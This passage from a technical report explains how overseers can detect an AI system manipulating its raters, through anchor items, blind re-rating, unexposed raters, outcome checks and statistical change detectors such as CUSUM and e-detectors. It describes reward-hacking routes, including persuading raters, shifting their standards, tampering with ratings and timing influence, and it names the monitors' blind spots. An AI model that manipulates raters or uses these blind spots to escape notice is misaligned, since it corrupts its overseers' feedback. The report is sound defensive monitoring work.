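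This is a particular problem when the second rater is another judge model. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families judge whether one sentence follows from another, and compared their answers with the majority view of 100 people. When k judges make errors with an average correlation of φ, the number of independent votes they are worth is

effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

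The nine judges' errors had an average correlation of 0.39, which makes their combined votes equivalent to 2.2 independent votes. Adding more judges of the same sort could never raise this above about 2.6. A typical pair is equivalent to 1.4 independent votes. Given the average correlation and the judges' average error rate of 32%, a second judge would be wrong on about 59% of the items the first one got wrong, compared with 32% if their errors were independent. The correlation ranged from 0.16 to 0.60 between pairs, so it is worth measuring before choosing a second judge.

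A judge's confidence doesn't help much, because other judges can share its confident errors. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) took 84 errors that one automated judge had made with high confidence and gave the same items to three language models. The models repeated the error in 218 of 252 verdicts, when about 121 repeats were expected. These were all natural mistakes. An output that training has tuned to one judge's weaknesses might be less likely to fool another judge, but an overseer shouldn't count on it.

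### Raters outside the loop

A rise in anchor marks shows that standards have moved, but not that the system moved them. The contractors may have become more lenient because of new guidelines or a new manager. To separate these causes, the overseer needs raters who have the same guidelines and managers but never see the system's work. If the exposed contractors mark the anchors 0.3 higher than in the spring and the unexposed ones mark them 0.2 higher, exposure accounts for the difference of 0.1.

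Experimental evidence suggests that exposure to a biased AI can change a person's own judgement. In *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, Glickman and Sharot (2024) showed people groups of 12 faces and asked whether the average expression was more sad or more happy. Exactly half the groups were more sad. After each answer, people saw the verdict of an AI that was biased towards "sad". The share of groups that people called sad before seeing the AI's verdict on them rose from 49.9% at the start to 56.3% during the exchange with the AI, reaching 61.4% in the last block of trials. People who saw other people's verdicts instead showed no such increase.

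The average rise is about 0.13 noise units. This result is closer to a standards shift than the one from the political opinion experiment, because it concerns how people judge new items of the same kind. But the participants saw an explicit verdict every time, while a contractor usually sees only the system's work and has to infer what the system treats as good.

Random assignment matters here because, if the contractors who avoid the system's work are the senior ones, a difference in marks could reflect experience. *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases* randomly divided 199 people into a group that received AI assistance and a group that didn't, and tested whether the AI's influence lasted after the assistance ended. An overseer could similarly choose some new contractors at random to mark only work by people for their first few months.

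Such a group is hard to maintain because its members need practice to stay consistent, but they stop being unexposed once they rate the system's current outputs. A persuasive output can also mislead them even if they have never seen the system before. The closest equivalent among judge models is a saved copy that nobody retrains or re-prompts. The system can't shift the copy's standards, but it can still learn to persuade the copy, as happened with Wang's fixed judge.

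### Outcomes and features

Some outputs have consequences that can be checked without anyone rating them, such as whether a program passes its tests or whether a restaurant has a booking. Wen and colleagues could show that approval had risen without an increase in correctness because their programming problems came with an average of 34 tests each, written by people with no time limit. For the reading questions, three to five people without time limits had settled the correct answers in advance.

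An outcome check can show that the system has persuaded raters its work is better than it is, but only in the respects the check covers. If approval rises and the pass rate doesn't, either the raters have become more lenient or the outputs have become more convincing, and the overseer can use anchors to tell which. Many tasks have no outcome check, and some outcomes arrive too late, as when a bug turns up six months after a contractor approved the code. The overseer also has to keep the checks out of training, because a system trained on them may learn to pass them without doing the work.

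Outcome checks usually can't reveal a selection effect, because the answers that spread the bias really are better. Finding one requires counting how often a feature appears in the winning and losing answers. Hahm and colleagues found that when only one answer in a pair mentioned "AI", that answer almost always won. When they weakened the link between the word and answer quality, only the winner mentioned "AI" in 22.56% of pairs, and only the loser did in 0.66%. When they removed the link, the word was instead slightly more common among the losers.

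A count alone doesn't show that anything is wrong, because some features, such as tests included with a program, should make an answer win more often. The overseer can check by building matched pairs, in which the two answers are similar apart from the feature. In such pairs, Hahm and colleagues' judge usually preferred the version without "AI". If answers with a feature win in real pairs but not in matched ones, the feature probably just appears alongside other qualities the raters prefer, which is the sign of a selection effect. If they win in both, the raters like the feature itself, and an outcome check has to show whether it makes answers better.

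Counting takes little data once the overseer knows what to count. Suppose that when only one answer in a pair contains a certain word, that answer wins 55% of the time. An overseer who had picked that word in advance would typically need about 400 such pairs to notice. An overseer testing 10,000 words at once would need about 2,100, because avoiding chance findings requires a stricter threshold. Word counts will miss a bias with no fixed wording, such as a political slant. To count that, the overseer needs a judge model to label each answer for it.

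For direct tampering, the overseer can use a simpler reference, a second copy of each rating stored where the system can't write to it. The overseer then compares this copy with the rating used in training.

The table sets the references against the four routes. Combining them is necessary, since none covers everything.

| Reference | Standards shift | Output-level persuasion | Selection effect | Direct tampering |
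|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anchor items | Yes | No | No | Only if it alters anchor scores too |
| Rescored old outputs | Yes, since the first scoring | No | No | Only if it altered the earlier scores |
| Blind re-rating | Yes | Only if the second rater resists the same output | No | Yes, if the second ratings are out of reach |
| Unexposed raters | Yes, and separates it from drift that all raters share | Only if they resist the same output | No | Yes, if their ratings are out of reach |
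| Verifiable outcomes | Yes, but mixed with persuasion | Yes, for whatever the check covers | Rarely, since the favoured answers are better | Yes, if the results are out of reach |
| Feature counts | No | Partly; they show what wins, not whether it should | Yes, if the feature is on the list | No |

### How raters drift on their own

Ratings vary a good deal even without manipulation. Zhang and Esposito studied an AI agent that conducts job interviews by video. Between March and August 2026, three human trainers scored 2,611 recorded interviews, in 14 batches about two weeks apart. Differences between batches, which include any real change in the agent, explained 1.4% of the variation in scores. Adding the trainer's identity raised this to 16.2%, so scores depended far more on the trainer than on the batch.

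A difference between trainers nearly hid an improvement in the agent. One trainer scored alone until late May, when a second joined who marked the same batches 0.79 standard deviations lower. Over the whole period, the average score rose by only 0.002 standard deviations a month before adjustment for the trainers, and by 0.102 after it. The adjustment was possible because both trainers scored interviews from the same batches, so the difference between them couldn't come from a change in the agent.

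With overlap alone, a drift common to all raters looks the same as a change in the system. If both trainers had become more lenient by 0.1 standard deviations a month, the difference between them would have stayed the same, and the adjusted score would have risen by about as much as it did. Zhang and Esposito had to assume there was no shared drift, although they had some outside support, since complaints about interviews fell by about 10% a month relative to complaints about technical problems. An overseer worried about influence can't make that assumption, because the contractors all rate the same system and it may be pushing them all the same way. To detect a shared drift, the overseer needs anchors, unexposed raters or outcomes.

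Raters can also change in ways that an average doesn't show. Myford and Wolfe (2009), in *Monitoring Rater Performance Over Time*, analysed the scoring of a 2002 national English literature exam for American school students. As scoring went on, some raters' accuracy changed, while others began to use the points on the scale differently.

Zheng (2026), in *Do Reviewers Still Reward Lexical Complexity?*, found that expert reviewers reward complex vocabulary less than they used to. The study covers 124,615 human reviews of papers submitted to ICLR, a large machine-learning conference, from 2018 to 2025. The papers also changed over those years, so Zheng needed a rater that had stayed the same. He used 81,850 machine reviews, which one family of models wrote with one prompt within three months of 2025. In 2018–2020, human reviewers scored an abstract with many long general-vocabulary words 0.075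 standard deviations higher than a typical one. By 2023–2025, the advantage had shrunk to 0.002. In the machine reviews of papers from the same periods, it went from 0.109 to 0.094.

Reviewers may have stopped valuing elaborate prose once language models made it easy to produce, though Zheng notes that a change of taste would look the same. The study can't show whether reviewers became more lenient overall, because it standardised scores within each year. It does show that raters can change what they reward while their average score stays the same. It also shows a weakness of frozen judges, since a system trained on the machine reviewer's scores would still have been rewarded for long words after people had stopped caring about them.

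Judge models change abruptly when their developers update them. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (Zhang and Yang, 2026) compared old and new versions of three open models on the same research proposals. The newer Qwen model was 0.33 standard deviations more lenient, which is about as large as the rise in approval that Wen and colleagues measured for misleading programs. The newer Mistral model gave 93% of the proposals the same score, while writing a specific justification for each one. Its average score also moved, but the more important change was that its scores no longer separated good proposals from bad. An anchor check should therefore also cover the spread of the scores and the order in which the judge ranks the anchors.

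### Keeping the references usable

Zhang and Esposito recommend giving part of every batch to two raters, having at least one rater who works on every batch, and estimating the differences between raters before reporting any trend. A new version of a judge model counts as a new rater, so the old and new versions should score the same items before the switch. Zhang and Yang suggest about 200 calls for this. Questions about events leave less room for raters' standards to move than questions that call for judgment. The two main trainers in the interview study largely agreed on whether the video had frozen, but they were 1.40 standard deviations apart on delays in the agent's replies, where they had to judge how long was too long.

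Anchors should look like ordinary items, because contractors who can spot them may mark them more carefully than the rest. Luo and Gao describe placing test items in reviewers' normal queue without announcing them. Specially constructed anchors can also mislead when the rater is a model. The newer Gemma model that Zhang and Yang tested was 0.30 standard deviations stricter than its predecessor on a set that included deliberately clean and flawed proposals, but only 0.11 stricter on the ordinary pool, a difference that could be due to chance. Anchors should also come from the same kind of work as the items being rated, since the Mistral model that failed on research proposals could still tell good from bad in code review.

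Even good anchors become less useful as contractors come to recognise them and as changes in the system's style make them look dated. The overseer should replace them before that happens and have raters score both the old and new sets for a while, so that the change of anchors isn't mistaken for a change in standards. Each set needs its own baseline. New anchors can come from the system's recent outputs, provided that they are labelled by experts who have enough time and can run tests. The gap between contractors' and experts' ratings of those items then also measures persuasion, which partly makes up for the blind spot. Neither the anchors nor their labels should ever enter the training data.

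The labels have to be in place before monitoring starts. If someone labels an anchor after six months of reading the system's work, their standards may have shifted along with the contractors', and the gap would then not reveal the shift. Experts sometimes find that a label was wrong, as in Luo and Gao's audits. It is safest to keep both the original and corrected labels and recompute the baseline, so that a correction doesn't show up as drift.

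A reference can also fail by agreeing too closely with the labels it is used to check. Late in Luo and Gao's record, the human reviewers' labels no longer disagreed with the audit labels on any measure. Luo and Gao concluded that the reviewers' accuracy had become unmeasurable rather than perfect, and that nobody should report a figure for it after that point.

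## Building the detector

An overseer using blind re-rating can count an event each time the second rater finds the original rating too favourable to the system. Suppose events occur in 10% of re-ratings when nothing is wrong, and the overseer wants to know soon if the rate rises to 15%. This rise is the design shift, the change the overseer builds the detector to catch. One event is weak evidence of the shift, because one re-rating in ten is an event anyway. The detector therefore has to combine many re-ratings without knowing which came after the change.

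### The evidence in one re-rating

The likelihood ratio of an observation is its probability after the change divided by its probability before. For an event this is 0.15/0.10, or 1.5. For a non-event it is 0.85/0.90, or 0.944. The ratios of independent observations multiply, so their logarithms add, and the log-likelihood ratio is a convenient unit of evidence:

event: ln(0.15/0.10) = +0.405

non-event: ln(0.85/0.90) = −0.057

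While the event rate is 10%, each re-rating contributes an average of 0.10 × 0.405 − 0.90 × 0.057, or about −0.011. At 15%, the average is 0.15 × 0.405 − 0.85 × 0.057, or about +0.012. A running sum of the contributions therefore drifts down before the change and up after it.

The upward drift is the KL divergence D, the average evidence per observation that the distribution has changed. If f₀ is the distribution before the change and f₁ the distribution after it, D is the average of ln(f₁(x)/f₀(x)) over observations x drawn from f₁. Veeravalli and Banerjee note that D is positive unless the two distributions are the same. The size of the downward drift before the change is also a KL divergence, with f₀ and f₁ swapped. So as long as the two distributions differ, the sum drifts down before the change and up after it.

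The same method works for numerical scores. If scores are normally distributed and the design shift is δ standard deviations, a score x standard deviations above the baseline contributes δ(x − δ/2). D is δ²/2, so halving the shift cuts the average evidence per observation to a quarter.

### Adding up from zero

CUSUM keeps one number, S, which starts at zero. After each re-rating, the overseer updates it:

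S = max(0, S + log-likelihood ratio)

The detector raises an alarm when S reaches a threshold h. The table shows S over twelve re-ratings, along with the sum without the reset at zero.

| Re-rating | Outcome | Sum without reset | S |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Non-event | −0.057 | 0 |
| 2 | Non-event | −0.114 | 0 |
| 3 | Non-event | −0.171 | 0 |
| 4 | Non-event | −0.228 | 0 |
| 5 | Event | 0.177 | 0.405 |
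| 6 | Non-event | 0.120 | 0.348 |
| 7 | Non-event | 0.063 | 0.291 |
| 8 | Event | 0.468 | 0.696 |
| 9 | Non-event | 0.411 | 0.639 |
| 10 | Event | 0.816 | 1.044 |
| 11 | Event | 1.221 | 1.449 |
| 12 | Non-event | 1.164 | 1.392 |

S is still low, although four events in eight re-ratings look alarming. Veeravalli and Banerjee give h = ln γ as a threshold that guarantees an average of at least γ observations between false alarms. For γ = 1,000 the threshold is 6.9, and S is 1.392, only a fifth of that. Because e^1.392 is about 4, the results since re-rating 5 are about four times as likely at a 15% event rate as at 10%.

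The reset makes little difference over twelve re-ratings but a great deal over a thousand. Without it, the sum would be around −11 after 1,000 normal re-ratings. If the rate then rose to 15%, the sum would take about 900 re-ratings to climb back to zero, so a long good record would give the system a period of undetected influence. With the reset, S can never be below zero when the rate rises.

S always equals the unreset sum minus the lowest value that sum has reached, counting its starting value of zero. In the table, the unreset sum is 1.164 and its lowest value is −0.228, so S is 1.164 + 0.228 = 1.392. Subtracting the lowest value has the same effect as trying every possible change point and keeping the one that fits best, so the reset lets CUSUM handle an unknown change point without storing past ratings.

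The design shift sets the rate above which S drifts up on average instead of down. Here that rate is 12.4%, about halfway between 10% and 15%. If the true rate rises only to 12%, S still drifts slightly down on average, and with h at 6.9 an alarm takes roughly 3,000 re-ratings, compared with about 500 at 15%. A shift larger than planned is less of a problem. At a true rate of 20%, S rises by 0.035 per re-rating, about 80% of what it would gain in a detector designed for 20%. The overseer should therefore set the design shift near the smallest change worth catching.

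### What the optimality result covers

Lorden's 1971 guarantee for CUSUM holds only in the limit as false alarms become very rare. In 1986 George Moustakides proved an exact version, in which CUSUM has the shortest worst-case average delay among all detectors whose average run length (the mean number of observations between false alarms) is at least γ.

Lorden's argument builds on an older result about tests that stop as soon as they have enough evidence. *Beyond boundaries* (Bartroff and Tartakovsky, 2024), a review of Lorden's work, describes Abraham Wald's sequential test from the 1940s. The test adds up log-likelihood ratios until the sum crosses an upper or lower limit, and the limit it crosses determines which of two hypotheses is accepted. No other test with the same error rates needs fewer observations on average, whichever hypothesis is true. CUSUM amounts to running Wald's test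 repeatedly with the lower limit at zero, starting a new test each time one decides for "no change".

The guarantee requires that the observations be independent, that they all follow one distribution before the change and another after it, and that the overseer know both distributions. Feedback streams rarely meet any of these conditions exactly, and when a system's influence grows gradually, the observations after the change don't all follow the same distribution.

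Lorden's worst-case measure takes the average delay for the least favourable change point and the least favourable observations before it. For CUSUM, the worst moment for a change is when S is at zero. This measure is useful for monitoring a system that might time its influence, because it already accounts for a change that starts at the worst possible moment. Moshe Pollak proposed a milder measure that averages over past observations instead of assuming the worst ones. *Sequential change detection revisited* (2008) points out that Pollak's measure can never exceed Lorden's.

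### Other charts

To use Shewhart's chart for yes-or-no events, the overseer has to group re-ratings into batches. At the normal rate, a batch of 100 contains 10 events on average, with a standard deviation of 3, so the usual limit of three standard deviations above the mean is 19. If the rate rises to 30%, 99 batches in 100 exceed that limit, but at 15% only about one in ten does.

An exponentially weighted average gives recent observations more weight. After each observation x, the overseer replaces the average Z with (1 − λ)Z + λx. With λ = 0.01, Z is about as noisy as a plain average of the last 199 observations, which is steady enough to show fairly small shifts. Z has no reset, so after a run of unusually low values it must rise further to show an upward shift.

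Albert Shiryaev's rule tracks the probability that the change has already happened. It assumes a fixed chance of a change before each observation and updates the probability with Bayes' theorem. If the chance is 1 in 1,000 and the current probability is 1%, an event raises the probability to 1.6%. The rule has the shortest average delay for a given probability of false alarm, but only if the assumed chance is right. An overseer may have a good estimate of how often judge models change version, but has little basis for estimating the chance of a change when the system might choose its timing.

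The Shiryaev-Roberts rule avoids this assumption by letting the chance of a change shrink towards zero. It keeps a number R, which starts at zero and becomes (1 + R) × likelihood ratio after each observation. R adds up the evidence from every possible change point, while CUSUM keeps only the evidence from the best-fitting one. After the twelve re-ratings in the table, R is 33. If nothing had changed, its average value would be 12. *Numerical Comparison of Cusum and Shiryaev-Roberts Procedures for Detecting Changes in Distributions* (2009) notes that CUSUM is optimal for Lorden's worst-case delay, and Shiryaev-Roberts for a measure of delay that averages over possible change points. Veeravalli and Banerjee explain that this second measure is equivalent to the delay for a change that comes after a very long quiet period.

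All the likelihood-based rules so far need a design shift. The generalized likelihood ratio (GLR) instead estimates the size of the shift from the data. For every possible change point, it finds the event rate that best fits the re-ratings since then, and it uses the change point and rate with the most evidence. On the twelve re-ratings, it fits a rate of 50% to the last eight and reaches 4.1, compared with 1.4 for CUSUM. Much of that difference comes from fitting noise, so GLR needs a higher threshold. It also repeats the estimates after every observation, which takes more computation as the stream gets longer. Searching only a recent window limits the computation, but the best window length depends on the unknown shift.

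| Detector | What the overseer must supply | Where it does best | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shewhart chart | Normal level and spread | Large, sudden shifts | Slow on small shifts |
| Exponentially weighted average | Normal level and spread, λ | Small shifts, if λ suits their size | A low spell delays the alarm |
| CUSUM | Both distributions | A shift near the design size, starting at the worst moment | Shifts under about half the design size |
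| Shiryaev's rule | Both distributions and the chance of a change | Changes that arrive at random at a known rate | No basis for that chance if the system picks the moment |
| Shiryaev-Roberts | Both distributions | Changes after a long quiet period | Not the best in Lorden's worst case |
| GLR | Normal distribution and a family of changed ones | Shifts of unknown size | Heavy computation and a higher threshold |

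CUSUM or Shiryaev-Roberts is a sensible default for a stream of blind re-ratings. A Shewhart chart takes almost no extra work to run alongside it, and would catch an abrupt fault such as one caused by a new version of a judge model.

### Betting against "no change"

Scores from 1 to 10 are harder to handle than yes-or-no events because nobody knows their exact distribution, which may also change from week to week for harmless reasons. A newer family of methods controls false alarms without a full model of the scores.

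*Game-Theoretic Statistics and Safe Anytime-Valid Inference* (Ramdas, Grünwald and colleagues, 2022) explains these methods through a betting game. A gambler starts with $1 and bets against the claim that nothing has changed. No bet may have a positive expected profit if the claim is true. One allowed bet multiplies the gambler's money by 1.5 after an event and by 0.944 after a non-event. If the event rate is still 10%, the average multiplier is 0.10 × 1.5 + 0.90 × 0.944, which is 1. These multipliers are the likelihood ratios from before. If the rate is 15%, no other bet makes the money grow faster in the long run.

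The gambler's money is a running measure of evidence against the claim. Ville's inequality guarantees that if the claim is true, the chance that $1 ever grows to $1,000 is at most 1 in 1,000, however long the game lasts. The overseer can check after every rating and stop at any point without weakening this guarantee. Such a measure is called an e-process. It is never negative, and as long as nothing has changed, its expected value is at most 1 whenever the overseer decides to stop.

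A single e-process has the same flaw as a sum without a reset. After 1,000 normal re-ratings the gambler is nearly broke, and if a change comes later, he has to rebuild his fortune from almost nothing. Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo (2023), in *E-detectors*, solve this by giving the gambler a new dollar before every observation to start a new series of bets. The total money across all the series is a version of Shiryaev-Roberts, and the amount in the richest series is a version of CUSUM. After the twelve re-ratings, the gambler has put in $12 and holds $33, of which $4 is in the series that began at re-rating 5.

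The false-alarm guarantee has a short proof. While nothing has changed, the gambler's expected total at any stopping time is at most the expected number of observations, because one dollar is put in per observation. If the alarm goes off when the total reaches γ dollars, the expected number of observations before a false alarm is therefore at least γ. The argument doesn't require independent observations, a known distribution or a very large γ.

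With bounded scores, the overseer has to specify only the range and the highest normal average. Let X be the score rescaled to lie between 0 and 1, and let m be the highest average X can have while nothing is wrong. Shin and colleagues multiply the gambler's money by

1 + λ(X/m − 1)

where λ, between 0 and 1, is the share of the money at stake. Suppose marks run from 0 to 10 and the overseer monitors the gap between the original mark and the blind re-rating. The gap runs from −10 to 10, so X = (gap + 10)/20. If the normal average gap is at most 0.2, m is 0.51. With λ = 0.5, a gap of 3 multiplies the money by 1.14, and a gap of −1 multiplies it by 0.94. The spread and shape of the gaps can vary from week to week. The guarantee holds as long as the expected gap, given everything that came before, never exceeds 0.2 while nothing is wrong.

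The right stake depends on the size of the shift, which the overseer doesn't know. Shin and colleagues therefore split each dollar among many values of λ. The guarantee still holds because an average of e-detectors is also an e-detector, but it generally fails if λ is chosen in hindsight, as GLR would do.

One test of the method used eight seasons of results from the Cleveland Cavaliers, an American basketball team. The detector looked for a rise in the average margin per game from −1 or less to more than +1. It assumed only that no margin exceeded 80 points, and its average run length was at least 1,000 games. The Shiryaev-Roberts version raised an alarm in March 2015, during the first season after the star player LeBron James returned. The CUSUM version, with the same threshold, took until February 2016. Its running total can never exceed the Shiryaev-Roberts total, so it can't be faster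 unless the overseer knows enough about normal scores to lower its threshold.

This generality doesn't have to slow detection much. Shin and colleagues simulated a rise in the event rate from 50% to 60%, with a target of 500 observations on average between false alarms. CUSUM, which was given the true new rate, had a worst average delay of 91 observations. GLR, which assumed only that the new rate was between 51% and 99%, had a worst average delay of 124. The e-detectors made the same assumption as GLR, and their worst average delays fell between those two figures.

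A detector with an average run length of γ can still raise a false alarm early. For detectors of this kind, the chance of a false alarm within the first n observations is at most n/γ, so γ = 10,000 allows up to a 10% chance in the first 1,000. An overseer who wants to limit the chance of ever having a false alarm can start each new series of bets with less money than the last, so that the gambler's total stake never exceeds $1. The detector then reacts more slowly to later changes.

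### When the normal level is unknown

Shin and colleagues require the overseer to say in advance which averages count as normal. *Non-partitioned e-detectors for nonparametric sequential change detection* (Saha and Ramdas, July 2026) removes that requirement. The gambler now bets separately against every possible normal level, again with a new dollar before each observation. The detector raises an alarm when the smallest of the resulting totals reaches γ. An alarm therefore means that no single level fits the whole stream. The overseer doesn't need to know the baseline or the direction of the change.

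In the simulations, scores shifted after observation 500, and the threshold guaranteed an average of at least 1,000 observations before a false alarm. The detector took an average of 17 observations to detect a shift of one noise unit, compared with 28 for an earlier method that also works without a known baseline. A shift of one noise unit is large for feedback streams, where most measured effects are below half a noise unit.

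The method needs a long initial period without manipulation. Saha and Ramdas prove a limit on how likely a detector is to detect a change if it doesn't know the baseline and keeps the chance of ever raising a false alarm below α. In the re-rating example, suppose α is 1 in 1,000 and the rate rises from 10% to 15% after only 100 re-ratings. Such a detector then has at most a 26% chance of detecting the change, however long it runs. If the system has influenced its raters from the first rating, the stream looks exactly like one with a different normal level. Comparing it with its own past can't reveal the influence, so detection requires an outside reference such as anchor items.

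### Watching both directions

Most quality monitors are designed to detect drops. Teams investigate when user ratings fall but usually treat a rise as good news. Manipulation raises ratings, so a monitor that detects only drops will miss it, however sensitive it is.

A fall in the rate of over-favourable ratings, say from 10% to 5%, can still matter. The original raters may have become more careful, but the second raters may also have become as lenient as the first. To detect such a fall, the overseer runs another CUSUM that subtracts 0.693 for each event and adds 0.054 for each non-event.

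Running both detectors makes false alarms more frequent unless the thresholds go up. With e-detectors, the gambler can bet half of each dollar on a rise and half on a fall. The winning half then has to grow twice as much, which takes an extra 0.69 units of evidence, or about 57 more re-ratings at a rate of 15%. The extra re-ratings seem worthwhile for detecting changes in both directions.

Using both detectors also narrows what counts as "no change". The detector for rises keeps its guarantee at any rate up to 10%, and the detector for falls keeps it at any rate of 10% or more, so both guarantees hold only at exactly 10%. If the rate ordinarily varies between 8% and 10%, the overseer should build the detector for falls around a normal rate of 8%.

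### Separate detectors for topics and raters

Influence may affect only part of the stream, as when the chatbot trained by Williams and colleagues manipulated only the 2% of users who rewarded it. Suppose an assistant works on ten equally common topics and the event rate rises from 10% to 15% in just one. The overall rate rises to 10.5%, and a CUSUM designed for 15% will keep drifting down. An overall detector designed for 10.5% would get about a ninetieth as much evidence from each re-rating as a separate detector for the affected topic. The overall detector would have ten times as many re-ratings, but the separate one would still gather evidence about nine times as fast.

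If the rate rises in all ten topics, the combined detector has the advantage, because its stream has ten times as much data as any one topic. It therefore makes sense to run both kinds. Splitting e-detectors by topic doesn't require a higher threshold. Each re-rating belongs to one topic and adds one new dollar of bets there, so the overseer can add up the totals from all topics and compare the sum with the original threshold. The combined detector bets on the same re-ratings again, so each new dollar has to be split between it and the topic's detector.

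Splitting the stream by original rater can show which contractors are easiest to persuade. The overseer can also split it by second rater and set a normal rate for each, so that a stricter second rater joining isn't mistaken for a change in the system. The overseer should usually split by one factor at a time, because twenty contractors and ten topics would make 200 combinations, most with too few re-ratings to be useful.

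### Ratings that depend on each other

A second rater who has just caught an inflated mark may check the next mark more closely. Suppose this makes the chance of an event 19% after an event and 9% after a non-event. The long-run rate is still 10%, but events now cluster, and CUSUM counts the events in each cluster as independent evidence, so false alarms become more frequent.

E-detectors don't automatically solve this. They allow observations to depend on each other, but the expected value given the past must stay within the normal limit. Right after an event, the bet that was fair at 10% has an average multiplier of 0.19 × 1.5 + 0.81 × 0.944, or 1.05. The gambler can expect a profit even though nothing has changed, so the guarantee no longer holds.

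One remedy is to include the dependence in the definition of normal. Saha and Ramdas develop a detector for streams in which the chance of an event depends on the previous outcome, and it does not require either of the two rates in advance. Another remedy is to set the normal limit at the highest rate after any history, 19% in this example, but the detector would then miss a rise to 15%.

Changing how the overseer collects and groups the data is often easier. If a second rater does ten re-ratings in a sitting and any two of them have a correlation of 0.1, the ten provide only about as much information as five independent ones. The overseer can treat each sitting as a single observation, using the share of events in it as a score between 0 and 1. It also helps to mix items from different original raters and topics at random within each sitting, so that one contractor's bad afternoon doesn't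 fill a whole sitting with events.

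## Trading detection delay against false alarms

Raising a CUSUM's threshold makes false alarms rarer but delays real ones. To choose a threshold, the overseer needs exact measures of how often false alarms occur and how long detection takes. In the table, T is the number of the observation that sets off the alarm, and ν is the number of the first observation after the change.

| Criterion | Definition | Question it answers |
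|---|---|---|
| Average run length, γ | Mean of T when nothing ever changes | How much monitoring will pass, on average, before an investigation that finds nothing? |
| Lorden's delay | Mean of T − ν + 1 given all observations before ν, for the worst ν and the worst earlier observations; an alarm before ν counts as zero | How long would detection take if the change came at the worst possible moment? |
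| Pollak's delay | Mean of T − ν given only that no alarm came before ν, for the worst ν | If the detector has been quiet so far, how long would it take to notice a change? |
| Probability of ever raising a false alarm | Chance that T is finite when nothing ever changes | Is an alarm strong evidence in itself, however long the monitoring has run? |

*Asymptotic Exponentiality of the Distribution of First Exit Times* shows that the wait for a false alarm from CUSUM or Shiryaev-Roberts roughly follows an exponential distribution. The mean of that wait, the average run length γ, is therefore enough to estimate the chance of a false alarm within the first n observations, which is about 1 − e^(−n/γ). With γ = 10,000, the chance of a false alarm within the first 10,000 observations is about 63%.

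In practice, alarms can be more frequent than this. *A Method for Detecting Life-Threatening Signals in Serum Potassium Level* (2016) applied a detector with an average run length of 180 to the blood tests of heart attack patients. The formula gives a 28% chance of a false alarm within 60 measurements, but the detector raised an alarm within that period for 39% of the patients who survived. A higher threshold should have reduced this to 5%, but the actual rate was 23%. The study concludes that survivors' potassium levels did change, though by less than those of patients who died. Likewise, an overseer who gets too many alarms may have a sound detector that is picking up small, harmless changes.

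For CUSUM, Lorden's and Pollak's delays are practically equal. Wang and Xie (2022), in *Sequential change-point detection*, show that Pollak's delay equals the average delay for a change at the first observation, when S is still zero, and Lorden's has the same worst case.

Limiting the chance of ever raising a false alarm is much more demanding, since any detector with a finite average run length is certain to raise one eventually. Staking less on later change points, as in the betting game, limits this chance but can slow detection. With the example weights in *Multiple testing in multi-stream sequential change detection* (Dandapanthula and Ramdas, 2025), a change at observation ν can need up to ln(ν(ν + 1)) more units of evidence. If the rate of over-favourable ratings rises from 10% to 15% at the 10,000th re-rating, that is up to 18.4 units, or about 1,500 more re-ratings. Saha and Ramdas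 show that when the normal level is also unknown, the average delay becomes infinite, because the detector has some chance of missing the change forever.

Some overseers instead have a deadline for detecting a change, such as the start of the next training run. *Probability-Maximizing Change Detection* (2026) studies detectors that maximise the chance of an alarm within a fixed window after the change, for a given average run length. *State-of-the-Art in Sequential Change-Point Detection* (2011) describes limiting the chance of a false alarm within any period of a given length, but accepts the average run length as an adequate measure when observations are independent.

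### Why fewer false alarms cost so little

Lorden's 1971 result puts a price on rarer false alarms. For a fixed shift and a very large γ, the shortest worst-case delay that any detector can achieve is

delay ≈ ln γ / D

The logarithm arises because raising the threshold h makes false alarms exponentially rarer but lengthens the delay only about linearly. When nothing has changed, S can reach h only by chance. Wang and Xie show that each time S starts from zero, its chance of reaching h before it returns to zero is at most e^(−h). Each extra unit of threshold therefore makes false alarms about 2.7 times rarer. After a change, S gains D per observation on average, so the same extra unit adds only about 1/D observations to the delay.

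Doubling γ halves the number of false alarms and adds ln 2 / D, or 0.69/D, to the delay. For a shift of half a noise unit, D is 0.125, so the added delay is between five and six observations. Halme and Koivunen (2026) simulated a shift of this size in *Multi-stream Quickest Change Detection* and found that CUSUM's worst-case delay grew linearly with ln γ, with the slope 1/D that the law predicts.

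In the re-rating example, D is 0.01224. With γ = 10,000, ln γ is 9.21, and the law gives a delay of about 750 re-ratings, which is far too high.

### Better formulas for small shifts

Lorden's law describes what happens as γ grows without limit while the shift stays the same. For small shifts and realistic values of γ, two other approximations work better:

γ ≈ (e^h − h − 1) / D(before from after)

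delay ≈ (e^(−h) + h − 1) / D(after from before)

D(after from before) is the D used so far, the average rise in S per observation after the change. D(before from after) is the average fall in S per observation before the change. In the example, they are 0.01224 and 0.01090 respectively.

For γ = 10,000, the overseer first solves e^h − h − 1 = 10,000 × 0.01090 = 109, which gives h ≈ 4.74. The delay is then (0.009 + 4.74 − 1)/0.01224, or about 307 re-ratings.

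The two estimates differ by about 446 re-ratings, of which about 365 come from lowering the threshold h from 9.21 to 4.74. Lorden's law corresponds to setting h = ln γ = 9.21, which guarantees the required run length of 10,000 re-ratings but in practice gives an average of about 920,000 between false alarms. The guarantee is so loose because nine out of ten runs of S from zero end immediately with a non-event, so the chance of reaching h is much smaller than e^(−h). The other 81 re-ratings come from the resets, which lift S back to zero whenever it would have gone below. After a change, these lifts add up to about one unit of evidence.

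Even 307 is a worst case, because S is usually somewhat above zero when a change occurs. Mousavi and Reynolds, in *Monitoring Markov Dependent Observations with a Log-Likelihood Based CUSUM*, prefer to average the delay over the values S normally takes. By the same approximation, the average delay is about 270 re-ratings.

Both formulas leave out overshoot, the amount by which S jumps past the threshold. An event adds 0.405 to S, so S lands on average about 0.14 above the threshold of 4.74. The detector therefore behaves as if its threshold were slightly higher. Its true average run length is closer to 12,000 than 10,000, and its true delay is about a dozen re-ratings longer than 307. False alarms are therefore rarer than calculated, and the overseer can correct for the overshoot by lowering h a little.

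Overshoot matters more when events are rare, because each event then makes S jump further. Mousavi and Reynolds calculated an average run length of 29,249 for a CUSUM designed to detect a rise from 1% to 2.5%, while the formula gives about 21,000 for the same threshold. *Quickest Change Detection in Discrete-Time in Presence of a Covert Adversary* (Ramtin, Nain and Towsley, 2026) proves that both formulas become exact when the shift shrinks as γ grows and the overshoot disappears. Yes-or-no events meet that condition.

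The table gives delays for γ = 10,000, with each detector designed for the rate it has to detect.

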